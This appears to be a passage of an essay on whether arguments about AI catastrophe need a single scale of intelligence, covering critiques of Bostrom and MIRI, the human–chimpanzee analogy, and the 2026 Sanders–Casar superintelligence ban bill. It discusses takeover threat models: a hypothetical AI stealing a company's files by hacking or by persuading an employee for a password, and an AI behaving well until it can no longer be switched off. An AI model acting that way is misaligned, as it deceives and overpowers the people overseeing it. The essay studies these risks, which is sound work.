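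MIRI prefers to state the argument in terms of programming ability, one of the narrower capacities that could replace intelligence in Chalmers's version. Another reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, agrees with Davis that Bostrom should have considered models with several dimensions, but still predicts rapid progress in them unless there is a bottleneck. For example, a system might improve quickly at writing code but slowly at choosing experiments, and the slower ability would hold back the rest. So Bostrom's argument doesn't need a single scale, but without one it must assume that no ability the self-improvement loop depends on becomes a bottleneck.

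On power, MIRI replies that Bostrom is interested in intelligence as a kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or particular surroundings. If "intelligence" means this, more of it brings more power by definition, and the elephant isn't much more intelligent than the mouse. But we can't learn from a definition whether a bigger or faster AI would have more of this power, which Davis doubted.

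MIRI's better answer is about speed. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, because a slower machine could do the same work eventually. MIRI thinks the time saved is what would make a fast system dangerous. AI scientists who thought a million times as fast as humans could make 250,000 years of intellectual progress in three months. MIRI compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, which might let them dominate the people there. Unlike the time traveler, though, the fast scientists would have to build their technology, and MIRI grants that physical work could slow them down.

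Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to Davis in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence isn't a scalar (a quantity that a single number can describe), that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that humans have an enormous advantage over chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and that AI could gain a similar advantage over us.

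### Enough of the right abilities

This suggests a version of the risk argument that needs no scale of intelligence. To overpower people, a system would need only enough of certain abilities, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and research.

Suppose a system is trying to steal a company's files. It can break in by itself if its hacking score is at least 8. It can also succeed with a hacking score of only 3 if its persuasion score is at least 6, because it can then talk an employee into giving it a password.

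| System | Hacking | Persuasion | Total | Gets the files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 10 | yes, by breaking in |
| Q | 4 | 7 | 11 | yes, with a password |
| R | 7 | 5 | 12 | no |

R has the highest total but is the only system that fails. Squaring all the scores and all the required levels would not change these results. We also don't have to decide how much hacking counts relative to persuasion, as we would if we ranked the systems by overall intelligence. The company's security staff need to know the required levels and which systems meet them.

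The full argument has four steps.

1. A system with enough of these abilities, and some way to act on the world, could overpower people even if they resisted.
2. Developers may build such a system, or a group of systems that have enough of the abilities between them.
3. It might use its abilities against people.
4. People might not notice or respond in time.

None of these steps says how many times more intelligent than a human the system is, but each of them still needs support.

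Nobody knows how much ability an AI would need to be dangerous. Davis doubts that any machine could outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI answers that an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful, since human power has limits too and is still decisive against chimpanzees. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* suggests making the question more definite by separating abilities from resources, such as money, computer hardware and physical tools, and considering which abilities would bring a system more resources. A system that was good at hacking, for example, could steal money and use it to hire people to do physical work. But no government or corporation has taken over the world, which suggests that gaining power becomes harder at some point. Bostrom thinks AI might avoid some of the problems of large organizations, because its parts, unlike employees, needn't have goals of their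 own.

The abilities may also not develop together, and MIRI treats whether they will as one of the central questions. Self-improvement might produce a system that is excellent at programming but can't persuade anyone.

The third step concerns what the system would want. Davis argues that a master manipulator would have to understand human morality, and sees no technical obstacle to making a system follow a morality it understands. MIRI replies that we can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Similarly, a con artist may understand honesty very well without being honest. This shows that understanding morality isn't enough to make a system follow it, but not that a system would turn against people.

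As for responding in time, Davis proposes building in an off switch that the machine can't reach. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* objects that a system could behave well until the world depended on it too much to switch it off. How quickly abilities grow matters because a warning five years before a system passes the thresholds is more useful than one five days before. So the argument still needs measurements of the pace of progress, but they can be in months rather than units of intelligence.

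### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees supports the first step by giving an example of a decisive advantage. In the version that *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* presents and then questions, humans are somewhat like chimps but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on earth, including the future of chimps.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that human power doesn't come mainly from individual brains. Chimps even outperform humans on some working memory tests. Humans differ from chimps mostly in their ability to learn language, learn a great deal from one another, and cooperate closely in groups. These abilities let knowledge and technology build up over thousands of years. Vinding calls the arrival of language and of cumulative technology "zero-to-one" steps, which can happen only once. An AI system could improve our physics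 but couldn't repeat the step from having none to having some.

Vinding adds that much of the change happened long after our ancestors separated from those of chimps. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as we do, but nobody could teach it to them. Our power has since grown enormously while our brains have stayed roughly the same, which is a strong reason not to treat our present power over chimps as a measure of the difference between their brains and ours.

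One reply is that the brain still made the difference, because only humans could benefit from culture at all. Lukas Gloor argued this in a conversation with Tobias Baumann, which Vinding quotes and answers in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*. Gloor thought that a species above a certain threshold of intelligence gets all the benefits of culture, and that there might be a similar threshold for self-improvement. Vinding answers that there was no single threshold, because building a culture took many separate abilities, along with hands, vocal cords and upright walking, and because some people benefit from culture far more than others. But a defender of the risk argument can accept all this, because that argument also requires an AI to have several abilities and some way to act on the world.

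AI could also share our advantages of culture and numbers, because AI systems learn from human writing and developers can copy them. A decisive advantage also doesn't require a zero-to-one step. Armies with guns have defeated armies with spears, even though both sides had language, technology and the same kind of brain. If human power comes mostly from tools and organization, then AI systems with better tools and organization could be dangerous without being more intelligent in any deep sense. Vinding's argument works better against its main target, the idea that an improvement to one machine's "brain" could let it suddenly race ahead of everyone.

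Vinding also rejects the idea that future AI will be as incomprehensible to us as human politics is to chimps, because physics and economics would apply to any machine and we already know a good deal about both. This is a fair point, but understanding an AI would give us limited protection against it, since people can understand a chess program and still lose to it.

### Power without intelligence

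In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should drop the word "intelligence" and focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same biology as people who had no technology, but we can alter the planet's climate, so we are already "superintelligent" compared with them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to extend human power in the same way, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

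Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that for a catastrophe to happen, capable systems would also have to gain a great deal of power, and people would then have to lose control of them. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that we can keep systems from gaining that much power, so they try to make sure that powerful systems won't want to harm us. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power, for example by monitoring them and giving them only the access they need for their work. The two sides disagree about whether such precautions would work against very capable systems, and neither needs a scale of intelligence to make its case.

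The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view comes from cases where human help is useless. They mention chess, in which a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept all its moves. They expect few real tasks to be like this, because extreme speed rarely matters, and where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can leave the fast part to a narrow tool. They may be right about most work. But people with AI assistants can match a hostile AI only if the assistants are trustworthy, and assistants built by the hostile AI would give them little protection.

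### Claims of a ceiling near the human level

Davis's objection about measurement counts against anyone who says that AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as a human, since nobody has said what quantity is being multiplied. It counts equally against anyone who says that intelligence can't go much beyond ours. We would need a scale to claim that humans are at 90 per cent of the maximum, or at a tenth of one per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they say that complications and bottlenecks don't mean AI will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range". There may still be a wall, but the complications are no evidence about where it is.

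We can look for ceilings in particular tasks. Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range is wide and the room above it fairly small. A beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By some estimates, a perfect player would be rated around 3600. If so, the gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play.

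But with a rating 718 points lower, Carlsen would be expected to score only about 1.6 points in a hundred games, so the best human can be fairly close to the ceiling and still lose almost every time. Chess also has fixed rules and a small board, so we can infer little from its ceiling about how much better than humans a machine could be at research or strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, two areas that matter more for AI risk. They think trained people are already close to the limit in both. In forecasting, they attribute this to the randomness of much of what happens. Nobody, however intelligent, can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average.

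Results from 2026 give some reason to doubt these predictions. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters were statistically tied, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. We would expect a tie if both had reached the limit, but also if AI were on its way past the human level, so the next few rounds will be more informative. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This shows that the professionals weren't near a ceiling for that task. Narayanan and Kapoor could still point out, as they did about an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity willingly, so success at fundraising may not carry over to persuading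 someone to do something dangerous.

Rough ideas can be useful even when nobody can measure a ceiling. MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant, shortly after the invention of writing, who predicts that written records will make society's "knowledge level" rise faster and faster. The merchant has no unit of knowledge and couldn't predict anything precisely, but would still have predicted the future better than someone who expected no change.

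### Definitions in bills and company policies

A law that bans superintelligence has to settle which systems it covers, though a vague idea may be good enough for a forecast. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced such a law in September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as artificial superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they would. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

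The word "match" matters a lot because many people define AGI as AI that matches humans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the proposal, and that OpenAI's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If so, a ban on matching humans might have applied to a product already on sale. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the introduced bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and doesn't mention matching it. Even with that wording, a court would have to decide which humans to compare a system with, and how to treat one that is better at most things and worse at others.

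The test about disempowering humanity avoids these problems. It is a threshold like the ones in the risk argument, and it concerns the danger itself. But nobody can safely find out by experiment whether a system passes it, so regulators would have to rely on signs that a system is getting close.

The bill therefore also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that there are six, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,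 to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing today. The sponsors' press release says that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, another of the six characteristics. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. People could argue over whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill doesn't specify how much research a system has to automate.

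This is a serious criticism of the wording. The risk argument is about systems that have enough of several abilities together, whereas the bill would ban a system for having one. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, but hardly anyone would see it as a step toward superintelligence. The sponsors can reply that waiting for the whole combination would be too late, just as governments control enriched uranium before anyone finishes a bomb. But the uranium rules work partly because inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, and the phrase "greatly accelerate" gives inspectors no level to check. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, also argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the proposal goes too far.

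Some AI companies have set more specific thresholds. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, one sign of the most serious level of self-improvement was a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, had one threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and another for a year in which effective compute grew as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. METR's estimate of a doubled pace uses a different measure and a different starting period, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models had passed the second threshold.

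A company can compare its models with thresholds like these without measuring intelligence. But the company chooses the thresholds, can change them later, and judges whether its models have passed them. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that letting firms make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, defined advanced AI systems using a unit, the number of operations used in training. According to Congress Docket's summary, a system qualifies if its developers used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it, which can be checked against a company's records. However, the number of operations doesn't measure what the system can do. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Two years after a system just passed the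 threshold, a developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the definition wouldn't cover the new system. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress to approve.
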